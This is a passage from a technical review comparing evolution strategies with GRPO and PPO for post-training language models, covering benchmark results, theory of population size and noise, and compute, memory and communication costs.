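There is less evidence on harder mathematics, and it is no more consistent. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO scored 4.1 and 3.4 points higher than ES on MATH, while Hoy and colleagues found that ES scored 3.6 points higher than GRPO at 100 iterations and 5.2 points higher at 300. Hoy and colleagues used 500 test problems, where chance alone moves a score by about 2 points, and their result comes from the evaluation in which the untrained model's MATH score varied so much.

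In a more ambitious experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES on MATH problems rated 3 to 5 for difficulty, allowing up to 3,000 tokens per answer and giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This time they compared ES with three models released by other groups instead of training their own baselines: SimpleRL-Zero, trained with GRPO; Oat-Zero, trained with Dr. GRPO; and OpenReasoner-Zero, trained with PPO. They tested the models on OlympiadBench, Minerva, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and two American competitions, AMC and AIME 2024. They describe ES as competitive on all five tests but do not claim that it beats the other models.

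An advantage of comparing against released models is that their makers tuned them for high scores, so default settings did not handicap the baselines. But the models differ in more than the algorithm. SimpleRL-Zero and Oat-Zero learned from MATH, as the ES model did, whereas OpenReasoner-Zero learned from a collection that its developers compiled, and Qiu and colleagues warn readers about this difference. They also describe the released models as Qwen2.5-7B checkpoints, so at least some of them may have started from the general model rather than the mathematical one that ES used.

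The choice of ES checkpoints is a bigger problem. Without a separate validation set, the researchers picked checkpoints by their accuracy on the test benchmarks. They chose one from step 336 for its high average and another from step 192 because it did best on the MATH subset. A third is the step 160 model after ten more updates at half the learning rate. They say such selection is standard in the literature, and perhaps it is, but it still lets ES benefit from lucky fluctuations. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. And since Qwen2.5-Math can improve even with random rewards, only the comparison with the other trained models is informative.

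If the variance argument of Salimans and colleagues holds for language models, ES should do best on longer reasoning. But Hoy and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, as did Abdi and colleagues in their ES runs, so their experiments barely test this argument.

Ba and colleagues come closest to testing whether ES pulls ahead as answers get longer. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, for one pass through the mathematics collection DeepScaleR, again with matched computation. GRPO had the larger average gain in single-answer accuracy here too. This is some evidence against the idea, but one small model and one pass through the data are not enough to settle the question. The effect of model size is also unsettled, because none of these head-to-head comparisons uses a model with more than 8 billion weights.

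### Sudoku and ARC-AGI

Qiu and colleagues also used ES to train models on two kinds of puzzle that the models could hardly solve at the start. One is 4 × 4 Sudoku. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 800 puzzles for 2,500 iterations, with 32 perturbed models per iteration, for a total of 64 million attempted solutions. The main table shows accuracy on 200 test puzzles rising from 2.5% to 69.5%, but the appendix gives 2% and 66.5% for what looks like the same experiment.

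Either figure is a large improvement, but a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid has only 288 valid solutions, which the paper doesn't discuss. With 800 training puzzles, most test puzzles probably share a solution with a puzzle the model trained on, so we can't tell from the score how much the model learned to deduce solutions and how much it learned to recall them.

The second puzzle is ARC-AGI, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers replaced colours with digits and asked Qwen2.5-14B to write a Python function that applies the rule. After 1,500 iterations with 50 perturbed models on 200 tasks, accuracy on 200 other tasks rose from 0.2% to 29.5%.

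GRPO might struggle from such a low start. If every answer had a 0.2% chance of being right, a group of eight would contain a correct one only about 1.6% of the time, and the other groups would provide no signal from correctness. With ES, a single success anywhere in the batch is enough to distinguish one perturbed model from the rest. But a near-zero start doesn't always prevent GRPO from learning. GRPO with VERL raised Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0.1% to 13.0% on Countdown, where a reward for layout may have helped it get started.

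Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Ranke in which GRPO brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI itself. They did not run a policy-gradient baseline on either puzzle, so their results show that ES can learn such tasks, but not whether GRPO would have learned them as well from the same training puzzles.

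## Why thirty perturbed models can steer billions of weights, and when they cannot

Most of each ES update is noise, because a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions barely overlaps with the direction that increases reward fastest. Researchers long took this as a reason to avoid gradient-free training for large networks.

Malladi and colleagues quantify the objection. A gradient estimated from n random directions is correct on average, but its mean squared length is (d + n − 1)/n times that of the true gradient, where d is the number of weights. The extra length comes from movement in useless directions, some of which may do harm. Without knowing more about the problem, we can guarantee progress at every step only by cutting the learning rate by the same factor. For 7 billion weights and thirty directions, the factor is about 233 million, so a job that takes 100 steps with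 backpropagation would take about 23 billion.

Policy gradients, by contrast, get worse as answers get longer, which is the main reason to expect ES to do well on long answers scored only at the end. The formulas of Vemula and others, as Qiu and colleagues summarise them, give only a rough idea of the length at which ES might overtake policy gradients, because they leave out constant factors. With 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens as the action dimension, the formulas make searching over weights and searching over tokens equally efficient at a little over 200 tokens per answer, and ES more efficient for anything longer. This threshold should not be taken literally, since GRPO trains well on answers much longer than 200 tokens.

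Answer length probably affects ES too, through a different mechanism. A slight change in the weights can flip an early token and so change the rest of the answer. Ba and colleagues give this as the reason mirrored pairs of noise brought no advantage on GSM8K. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) moved a 7-billion-parameter model along a random direction and saw its Sudoku accuracy jump up and down over distances much shorter than the noise ES adds. If longer answers give more chances for such flips, they make the rewards in ES noisier. Neither group tested this by varying answer length.

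### Noise costs little where the reward is flat

A sideways step lowers the reward only if the reward surface bends downwards in that direction. Malladi and colleagues use this to replace the number of weights with the effective rank, which is the curvature of the loss summed over all directions, divided by the curvature in the sharpest one. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others have a curvature of one billionth each, the sum is 11 and the sharpest curvature is 1, so the effective rank is 11. They prove that if the effective rank near the current weights is at most r, random search with n directions is slower than ordinary gradient descent by a factor that grows with r/n rather than d/n, where d is the number of weights.

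The proof relies on an assumption about the model's effective rank that could not be checked, because measuring the effective rank of a large language model takes too much computation. In support, the paper cites earlier studies of neural networks in which most curvatures are close to zero and a few are much larger. It also cites Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), who found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small number of dimensions can fine-tune a pretrained model as effectively as adjusting all of its weights.

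MeZO's behaviour gives the theory some indirect support. It was not much faster with LoRA, although LoRA has far fewer parameters to search. It also worked only when a prompt made the task resemble pretraining, which fits the theory's assumption that the model has in effect already trained on something like the task. But the theorem applies to a smooth loss. ES smooths a right-or-wrong reward by averaging it over perturbed models, and the theorem does not show that the smoothed reward has a low effective rank.

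In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to rewards. They propose that a small set of sharply curved directions governs most of the improvement, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to model size. One reason they give is that when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 GSM8K problems with fixed settings, the training reward rose quickly, peaked and then fell, both with ES and, less cleanly, with GRPO.

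A simple model reproduces the curve. It is a hill in 128 dimensions, with 16 sharply curved directions and the rest twenty times less curved. Updates soon reach the top along the sharp directions, and the reward rises. Meanwhile, noise moves the weights around in the other directions, where the pull back towards the top is weak, and these small losses add up until they outweigh the gains. A larger population reduces the noise and makes the later decline milder. Stopping when the reward peaks or shrinking the steps over time should also help. Such a landscape would be enough to produce the curve, but Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvatures of a real one, and they mention other possible causes, such as drifting from one hill to another.

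They also tested whether useful perturbations become harder to find as models grow. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on three tasks, they scored pools of 240 perturbed models and calculated how much the best of N would improve on the starting model. When the noise was small, the gain rose quickly with N and flattened at around 30 to 40. The gain should flatten later for larger models if useful perturbations are rarer in them, but it did not.

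The flattening shows little by itself, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, because the best of N draws from almost any distribution behaves this way. For a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.04 above, and the best of 50 is only 2.25 above. Finding improvements doesn't require a low dimension either. On any smooth slope, about half of all sufficiently small random steps lead upwards, whether the slope has two dimensions or two billion, though in two billion they climb very little for their length. The experiment does show that curvature did not outweigh these small gains in the larger models.

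### How common better models are near the starting weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) used noise five times as large as in Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs and measured the share of random perturbations that improve a model's score by at least a chosen margin. On Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this share rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola describe better models as hard to find near a small model but densely packed around a large one, like a thicket.

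The thicket seems to come from varied pretraining. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue simple curves, then perturbed its weights at random and tested the perturbed networks on a straight line. Without pretraining, none came close to continuing the line correctly. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so perturbing it could improve little. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct.

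They also used the thicket for post-training without any updates. Their method draws perturbed models at random (5,000 in a Countdown run with a 7-billion-parameter model), keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. On models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES for the same training compute, though answering a question takes fifty times as much compute. Some of the gain came from better formatting. The perturbations that helped most on one task also tended to hurt performance on others.

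Picking the best of thousands of noisy scores will always pick some lucky ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, a 2026 study, gives a more cautious figure. It repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 perturbed models at each noise size, and re-scored 20 of them. Random search does find better models, but on GSM8K only a fifth of the re-scored models counted as experts on average.

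### Thirty worse models can still give a good update

Dailey and colleagues show that ES can keep improving a model even when almost none of the perturbed models are better than it. ES therefore does not need some of the thirty perturbed models to be better so that the update can move towards them, which is the simple account the results above suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4 × 4 Sudoku and on Countdown, using the settings from the original Countdown experiments and 800 training problems, and scored the current model alongside the perturbed ones. Early on, a sizeable share of the perturbed models did better than the current model. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero and stayed there, but the current model kept improving. Xin Qiu co-authored both this paper and Liang and colleagues', so much of the explanation for ES comes from the people who introduced it to language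 models.

This is possible because the z-score subtracts the population's mean, so a drop in reward that all thirty models share cancels out and only their differences count. In a space this large, random noise vectors have almost exactly the same length. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001, the length is about 84, with a standard deviation of 0.0007, so all the perturbed models are almost equally far from the current one. If the curvature is spread over enough directions, they also lose about the same amount of reward to it. They still differ in how far they happen to move in the direction that increases reward.

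The number of directions with substantial curvature need not be large. In Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model, the population's mean can be k standard deviations below the current model only if at least 2k² directions have substantial curvature, which is 18 directions for three standard deviations. This fits Liang and colleagues' small set of curved directions, as long as the set is not tiny.

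Dailey and colleagues checked that the ranking of bad models still carries information. They tried the same 300 directions at nine noise sizes, and directions that did relatively well at a large size mostly did relatively well at a small one too. Reducing the noise size to 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced more perturbed models that beat the current one, but training made less progress because random variation in the reward obscured the real differences between models. Following only the best of the thirty directions, scaled down to the length of a normal update, also worked, but less well than averaging all thirty.

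Their analysis separates the movement along the gradient from the movement across it. With 7 billion weights and N = 30, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part, and over a whole run it adds up like a random walk. For a surface that curves downwards, the expected gain from one update is roughly

gain = α · σ|g|²/s − α² · C/(2N),

where |g| is the steepness of the slope, s is the standard deviation of the perturbed models' rewards and C is the curvature summed over all directions. By comparison, the average perturbed model loses σ²C/2. With the standard settings, the update's own curvature loss is 120 times smaller than that. A factor of 30 comes from averaging thirty noise vectors, and a factor of 4 comes from α being half of σ. Thirty steps that each go too far can thus average out to one short step that goes the right way.

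In this formula, N affects only the loss from curvature. Once that loss is small, more perturbed models add almost nothing to the gain per update, and on Sudoku the measured gain leveled off near N = 30. But thirty is enough only at that learning rate. A larger population allows a larger α, and if we choose the best α for each N, the gain per update grows in proportion to N as long as the approximation holds.

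Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove a related result for rewards that vary continuously with the weights. If the total number of perturbed models in a run is fixed and the learning rate is proportional to N, the number per update, then close to a given set of weights the expected movement and accumulated noise are the same for every N. A few updates with large populations therefore have about the same effect as many updates with small ones. This helps make sense of the older MeZO results, which took 20,000 steps with two perturbed models each, or 40,000 in total. Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs took 500 steps with thirty each, or 15,000 in total, although they scored each model on many more examples.

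### Tied rewards

Right-or-wrong rewards break this equivalence because they can tie. Suppose there is one training prompt and two perturbed models, and each model solves it independently with probability p. They tie if both succeed or both fail, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If the two models in a mirrored pair each answer a question correctly with probability p, independently of each other, their right-or-wrong rewards tie half the time at p = 0.5 and 82% of the time at p = 0.9. A tie doesn't show which direction is better. Ties almost never happen when the reward is the log-probability of the correct answer, which MeZO usually trained on. Cho and Han set out to explain why training with that kind of reward succeeds with a single mirrored pair, while training with right-or-wrong rewards often seems to need a population of about thirty.

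With B prompts in the batch, two models tie if they get the same number right. Cho and Han approximate the probability of this for a mirrored pair as

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · p(1 − p) · (1 − κ)),

where κ is the correlation between the two models' successes on individual prompts. Ties become rarer with more prompts and more common when p is near 0 or 1 or when the two models succeed on the same prompts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with 16 prompts, p was 0.466 and κ was 0.424, so the formula gives 0.186. The measured share of ties among 200 pairs was 0.190. Over twelve combinations of model and batch size, the average error was 0.020.

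If pairs tie independently, all N pairs tie with probability qᴺ. In the example above, that is 0.036 for two pairs, so only about one update in 28 would have no usable difference. Across the twelve combinations, two to five pairs were enough for a 95% chance of at least one usable difference. Ties therefore explain why a single pair is risky with small batches, but not why thirty would be needed.

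Cho and Han instead attribute the failure of very small populations to the z-score. With two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, whether the pairs differ by one correct answer or by ten. Raw reward differences shrink when there is little to learn from them, and so does the update, whereas the z-score always gives a full-sized step. They tested this with two pairs on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on GSM8K and TREC. Accuracy collapsed in all six combinations of model and dataset with z-scores but in none with raw differences, where it improved in five and held level for the smallest model on GSM8K.

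The test has a weakness, though, because it used the same learning rate with and without z-scores. Given the values of p and κ above, a typical raw difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is about 0.13, while a typical z-score is 1, so the runs with z-scores took steps seven or eight times as long. According to Dailey and colleagues' formula, long steps built from very few directions are harmful in themselves, so a lower learning rate might also have rescued those runs.

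Ba and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, where z-scores gave higher training rewards than no normalisation. The two results probably do not conflict, because they used single perturbations rather than mirrored pairs. Their raw rewards therefore included the average reward, which multiplies every noise vector and adds only noise to the update. The z-score removes this average, whereas in a mirrored pair, subtracting one reward from the other already removes it.

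### When the starting model almost never succeeds

GRPO also gets no learning signal from a tie, which occurs when all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward. If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, eight sampled answers are all wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66. If it solves a prompt 95% of the time, all eight are right with the same probability. With 30 answers, the probability of either tie falls to 0.21. ES also learns nothing from a prompt that every perturbed model fails, because the prompt adds zero to every model's reward.

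For the same number of scored answers, evolution strategies and GRPO are about equally likely to produce no correct ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, starts at 0.1% accuracy on Countdown. For simplicity, we assume that every answer has this chance of being right, independently of the others. Thirty perturbed models on 200 puzzles produce 6,000 answers, and the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.25%. For GRPO on the same puzzles, the chance is also 0.25% with 30 answers per puzzle, but 20% with eight.

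The methods differ more in how they use a rare success. If one attempt in thirty succeeds, the z-score in ES and the advantage in GRPO are both 5.39. GRPO uses backpropagation to make the tokens of the correct answer more likely. ES, with the standard settings, moves the weights about 9% of the way towards the perturbed model that succeeded, which may well not be far enough to solve the puzzle again. A single success therefore seems to help GRPO more than ES.

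ES may be better than GRPO at finding a correct answer. When a model is confidently wrong, all eight of its samples can repeat the same mistake, whereas noise in the weights changes the model itself. Ba and colleagues prove that taking one answer from each of several models is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as taking the same number from a single model whose success rate equals their average. For example, two models with success rates of 20% and 0% find a correct answer 20% of the time, while two attempts by a model with a 10% success rate do so 19% of the time. The advantage is small in this example, and it can vanish if the noise lowers the average success rate, as it did later in Dailey and colleagues' runs.

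The Countdown results show that both methods can still learn when starting accuracy is 0.1%. But if no answer succeeds under either kind of noise, neither method can start learning from a right-or-wrong reward. Training then needs partial credit, such as a reward for correct formatting, or easier prompts at first.

### Whether larger models need larger populations

According to *Beyond the Best Guess*, researchers had long assumed that ES needs thousands of perturbed models, and classical theory suggests that the number should grow with network size. Ba and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with four population sizes.

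Training reward on GSM8K after 300 updates:

| Model | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

They count a population as sufficient if its reward is within 0.01 of the reward with N = 64. The smallest model needed 32 perturbed models and the other two needed 16, so they conclude that larger models need fewer. With N = 8, the smallest model's reward even fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300, as one would expect if the noise in each update lowered the reward more than the signal raised it.

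However, the larger models also had less room to differ because they were already close to a perfect score. As a share of the gap between the N = 64 reward and a perfect reward of 1, the shortfall from using 16 perturbed models instead of 64 is 7.5% for the smallest model, 3.3% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. With eight, the figures are 18%, 10% and 13%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model clearly needs a larger population than the other two, but there is little sign that the required population falls further between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These are training rewards on a single task, so they do not show how population size affects accuracy on new problems.

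The other measurements also indicate that the required population does not grow with the model, at least in this range. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the curves flattened at about the same N for models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Gan and Isola found that better models are more common around larger ones, up to 32 billion weights. Their result is weaker evidence about ES than it looks, because ES can make progress even when none of its perturbed models is better than the current one.

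Much larger populations are possible because low-rank noise reduces the compute each perturbed model needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports training runs with up to 1,048,576 perturbed models. Extra models are of little use, however, when there is too little data to tell them apart. With only four text sequences per batch, the population of 1,048,576 did no better than one of 262,144, and it did better only as the batches grew.

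## Compute, memory and wall-clock time

Training runs can be compared on four measures: the amount of arithmetic, the memory used, the data sent between processors, and the wall-clock time. A method can do better on one and worse on another, so calling it "more efficient" means little without saying which was measured.

### Counting the arithmetic

Hoy and colleagues estimated the arithmetic behind their comparison with a simple count. If a model has P weights, running it on a text of L tokens (a forward pass) takes about 2PL operations, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Backpropagation adds about 4PL. For ES they count one forward pass per answer. For GRPO they count a forward pass through the model in training, another through the starting model, and the backward pass, which makes 8PL per answer. The totals are

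GRPO: 8 · T · B · K · PL

ES: 2 · T · N · D · PL,

where T is the number of updates, B the number of prompts per GRPO update, K the number of answers per prompt, N the number of perturbed models, and D the number of prompts that each perturbed model answers.

| Run | Updates | Answers scored | Operations per answer | Total, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (B = 63, K = 8) | 80 | 40,320 | 8PL | 1 |
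| ES (N = 30, D = 200) | 100 | 600,000 | 2PL | 3.7 |
| ES (N = 30, D = 200) | 300 | 1,800,000 | 2PL | 11.2 |

ES needs a quarter as much compute per answer as GRPO, but it used more in total because it scored 15 times as many answers in the shorter run and 45 times as many in the longer one.

The count includes a pass through the starting model that GRPO did not need, because this experiment had no KL penalty. Dropping that pass lowers GRPO's compute to 6PL per answer and raises the ratios to 5.0 and 14.9. But the count also omits generating GRPO's answers, which happens before the forward pass used in training. Generation takes about another 2PL, which returns the total to 8PL and the ratios to 3.7 and 11.2. The count also uses the same L for both methods, although training can change how long a model's answers are.

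The ranking can reverse when the number of answers is equal, as it was in Qiu and colleagues' Countdown experiments. By the same count, GRPO did at least four times as much arithmetic as ES in those runs, and ES scored higher. ES also scored higher in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, but there it did more arithmetic than GRPO.

Arithmetic is also a poor guide to time, because generation is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves. A training pass handles all the tokens of a finished answer together. Generation produces one token at a time, and the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one. Suppose that generating an answer takes time g and that GRPO's training passes on it take time t. If both methods generate at the same speed, ES finishes first only if it scores fewer than

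1 + t/g

times as many answers as GRPO. The training passes need about three times the arithmetic of generation but use the processor better, so t/g should normally be below 3. ES can then afford at most four times as many answers, and fewer if generation takes up most of GRPO's time. Fifteen times as many is far too many. To compete on time in a case like this, ES has to generate answers faster than GRPO does, and the main thing that could let it do so is the memory it frees.

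### What each method keeps in memory

Backpropagation works through the layers in reverse and needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, so the program has to store or recompute them. It produces one gradient per weight, and the Adam optimiser keeps two running averages per weight. At four bytes each, those averages take 56 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, four times as much as the weights at two bytes each. A KL penalty usually requires keeping the starting model in memory too.

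Plain ES needs only enough memory to hold the weights and the noise for one layer at a time, and to generate text.

Sun and colleagues measured the difference on GSM8K with full-parameter training. Their two-stage method ESSAM needs no more memory than plain ES, because it runs its two rounds of perturbed models one after the other. The table gives memory in GiB (1 GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes) and ESSAM's training time as a multiple of GRPO's.

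| Model | PPO | GRPO | ES and ESSAM | ESSAM's time ÷ GRPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.3 | 34.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 123.4 | 70.8 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 209.0 | 102.2 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 314.4 | 212.9 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.2 | 65.7 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 201.2 | 92.6 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 314.4 | 219.5 | 21.5 | 2.2 |

ESSAM used 8 to 13 times less memory than GRPO and 15 to 21 times less than PPO. The ES run for the 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single 24-gigabyte card, while the GRPO run needs at least three 80-gigabyte cards.

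The exact ratios are less certain. PPO used almost the same amount of memory on the two largest models, 314.40 and 314.44 GiB, which is close to the capacity of four 80-gigabyte cards, so those runs may have filled the memory available. Sun and colleagues generated answers with vLLM, a program that stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the number and length of the answers in progress, and the user can limit its size. A PPO or GRPO run could therefore probably use less memory if it generated fewer answers at once.

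The ES memory figures also cover only one copy of the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the weights alone take at least 13 of the 19.9 GiB, so a second copy would not fit. Running eight perturbed models on eight processors takes eight copies, or about 159 GiB in total, though each processor still needs only 19.9 GiB. ES therefore reduces the minimum hardware needed for a run more than it reduces the total memory of a large parallel run.

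GRPO takes less memory with LoRA, because it needs gradients and optimiser averages only for the small added matrices. It still has to backpropagate through the whole model and store activations. Sun and colleagues did not measure GRPO with LoRA, so their tenfold saving applies to full-parameter GRPO.

ESSAM saved memory, but it took longer than GRPO on six of the seven models, typically about twice as long. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, on which ESSAM's run was also shorter than its run on the smaller 3-billion-parameter model. Fewer updates or more processors could explain the shorter run, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell, and its table of training times has no unit.

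### What the processors have to exchange

When several processors train a model with GRPO, each computes a gradient from its share of the answers, and they have to combine these gradients before each update. At two bytes per weight, one gradient for a model with 7 billion weights is 14 gigabytes. Exchanging gradients can hold up a run if the connections between processors are slow.

The seeds and rewards that ES processors exchange are tiny by comparison. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses four bytes for each seed and four for each reward, so those for an update with 30 perturbed models take up 240 bytes.

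In return, every processor has to regenerate all the noise itself. Thirty perturbed models with 7 billion weights each require 210 billion random numbers per update, and adding processors does not reduce how many each one must generate. This matters little when each perturbed model writes 200 long answers, which take far more arithmetic, but it would matter a great deal if each wrote only one.

Not every implementation keeps its messages small. The published ESSAM algorithm broadcasts model weights to all processes twice per update. This is convenient on one machine with fast internal connections, but it would be a poor choice for machines in different places.

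### EGGROLL: thousands of perturbed models in one batch

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduces EGGROLL, a method meant to make ES generate faster. It addresses a limit on how quickly processors can read memory. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. Unless it performs about 300 operations for every byte it reads, it spends part of its time waiting for data.

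Ordinary text generation avoids this by generating many answers at once, so each read of the weights serves the whole batch. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a batch of 324 answers is enough to reach 300 operations per byte.

ES loses this benefit if every answer comes from a different perturbed model. The processor must then read a separate weight matrix for each answer, so it performs less than one operation per byte read, however large the batch is. It runs at less than a three-hundredth of its potential speed.

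Plain ES limits this waste by having each perturbed model answer many prompts. With 200 prompts, as in the Countdown runs, the formula in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* gives about 190 operations per byte for a layer of that width. That is well short of 300, but the waste becomes severe only with thousands of perturbed models that each answer a few prompts.

EGGROLL solves the problem by building each layer's noise from two random vectors, a with one number per output and b with one number per input, instead of drawing a separate random number for every weight. The noise on the weight that connects input j to output i is aᵢ × bⱼ. A layer of 8,192 by 8,192 then needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. The resulting noise matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of b. EGGROLL can also add several such matrices to make noise of a higher rank.

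The advantage appears when the layer processes an input. If W is the layer's weight matrix and u the input, then

(W + σabᵀ)u = Wu + σ(b·u)a.

The first term, Wu, contains no noise, so the processor can compute it for the whole batch in one large multiplication, reading W only once for all the perturbed models. The second term needs only the number b·u and then a multiple of a, so the program never has to build the noise matrix. For example, if u = (1, 2), a = (1, −1) and b = (0.5, 1), then b·u is 2.5, and the noise adds σ × (2.5, −2.5) to the output.

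For a layer of width 8,192, this adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic. The batch size needed to keep the processor busy rises only from 324 to 352, and each answer in the batch can come from a different perturbed model.

The program can also compute the update as a single matrix product, because the update is the sum of all the rank-one matrices, each multiplied by its reward. Although each matrix has rank one, a sum of N of them can have rank N. The populations in the paper were large enough for the updates to reach full rank, so EGGROLL, unlike LoRA, does not confine weight changes to a small subspace.

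#### Does the simpler noise do any harm?

Theory suggests that using rank-one matrices makes the updates only slightly worse, even though they are a very unusual kind of random matrix. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* proves that the expected update approaches that of ordinary ES as the rank r increases, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/r. It also proves that the two updates converge for any fixed rank as the model grows, provided that the noise scale shrinks fast enough.

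Those proofs concern averages or limits, but a real run uses a finite population. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the extra randomness for a reward that changes linearly with the weights near the current model. This randomness is inversely proportional to the width of the matrix, and is 0.098% at a width of 4,096. Real rewards are not linear, as the jumps in Sudoku accuracy showed, so the figure is only a rough guide to the rank's effect.

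EGGROLL evaluates each noise direction twice, in a mirrored pair. To save time, Kaya and Hashemi evaluated each direction once and used a leave-one-out estimator, in which the other perturbed models provide the baseline. They compared the two versions for equal time in fourteen post-training settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The single-evaluation version did significantly better in eleven settings and significantly worse in none. This fits Ba and colleagues' finding that mirrored pairs brought no advantage on GSM8K.

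#### How fast it is, and against what

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched generation, and a more than hundredfold speedup over naive ES at large population sizes. The speed test used one GPU and a linear model of width 8,192, with a batch of up to 1,024 and noise generated before timing began. Generating the noise during the run lowers the speed. The hundredfold speedup cannot apply to a run like those on Countdown, which reuses each perturbed model for 200 prompts and so already has fairly high processor utilization.

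The comparisons with GRPO use RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. RWKV-7 keeps a fixed-size state for each answer in progress, whereas a transformer's KV cache grows as the answer gets longer, so RWKV-7 leaves more memory for generating answers in parallel. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same elapsed time on one GPU, with three seeds each. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at once and made 618 updates, while GRPO generated 64 at once and made 915. If every update used one such batch, EGGROLL evaluated about eleven times as many answers.

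On GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs, EGGROLL generated 8,192 answers at once, compared with GRPO's 256, and again scored higher. It also beat GRPO after training a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR with 128 GPUs, though the paper says in one place that this run took 24 hours and in another that it took 12.

These results show that ES can make up for needing many more answers by generating them in bigger batches. But part of the gap probably comes from the GRPO implementation. A GRPO system can generate answers in large batches with a separate inference program and then train on them in smaller batches, so the limit of 64 answers is not a property of the algorithm. RWKV-7 also suits EGGROLL unusually well. On Qwen transformers, where the KV cache takes up some of the freed memory, the paper reports performance similar to GRPO's.

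The researchers used only EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-parameter model, because Adam's memory use made GRPO infeasible in their set-up. After 12 hours of training on DeepScaleR with 32 GPUs, accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025, but only from 11% to 13% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Adam's running averages for 14 billion weights take 112 gigabytes, too much for a single GPU, but training libraries can divide them among many GPUs, and DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, a far larger model. The obstacle was therefore the set-up, and the experiment shows that EGGROLL works at this size but not how GRPO would have performed.

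### Time to a fixed accuracy on 128 GPUs

The largest reported speed advantage over a policy-gradient method comes from ESSA, a different method from ESSAM. ESSA first fine-tunes LoRA matrices on worked examples, then uses CMA-ES to adjust only a few thousand numbers derived from those matrices. Korotyshova and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on PRM800K, a collection of mathematics problems, using 16 to 128 GPUs, and measured the time until accuracy on MATH500 reached 83.5%. On 128 GPUs, ESSA reached that accuracy up to 7.8 times faster than GRPO.

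The baseline was LoRA-GRPO, which trains only the added matrices. It exchanges gradients only for those matrices, so the result is harder to explain by communication. The researchers derive a condition under which an ESSA update is faster than a gradient update. ESSA can generate more answers than the gradient method, as long as the extra generation takes less time than backpropagation and gradient exchange. The time for gradient exchange grows with the size of the model. But the researchers point out that this condition describes full-parameter training, not the baseline in their speed test.

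A fixed target also favours the method that improves fastest at first. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, ESSA levelled off early while LoRA-GRPO kept improving, and they finished at 85.3% and 84.7% respectively, less than one standard deviation apart. ESSA would have looked much better than LoRA-GRPO if the comparison had used the time to reach a low target instead of the final score. The 7.8-fold speedup is useful to someone who wants to reach 83.5% quickly on 128 GPUs, but it is not a general ratio between ES and GRPO.

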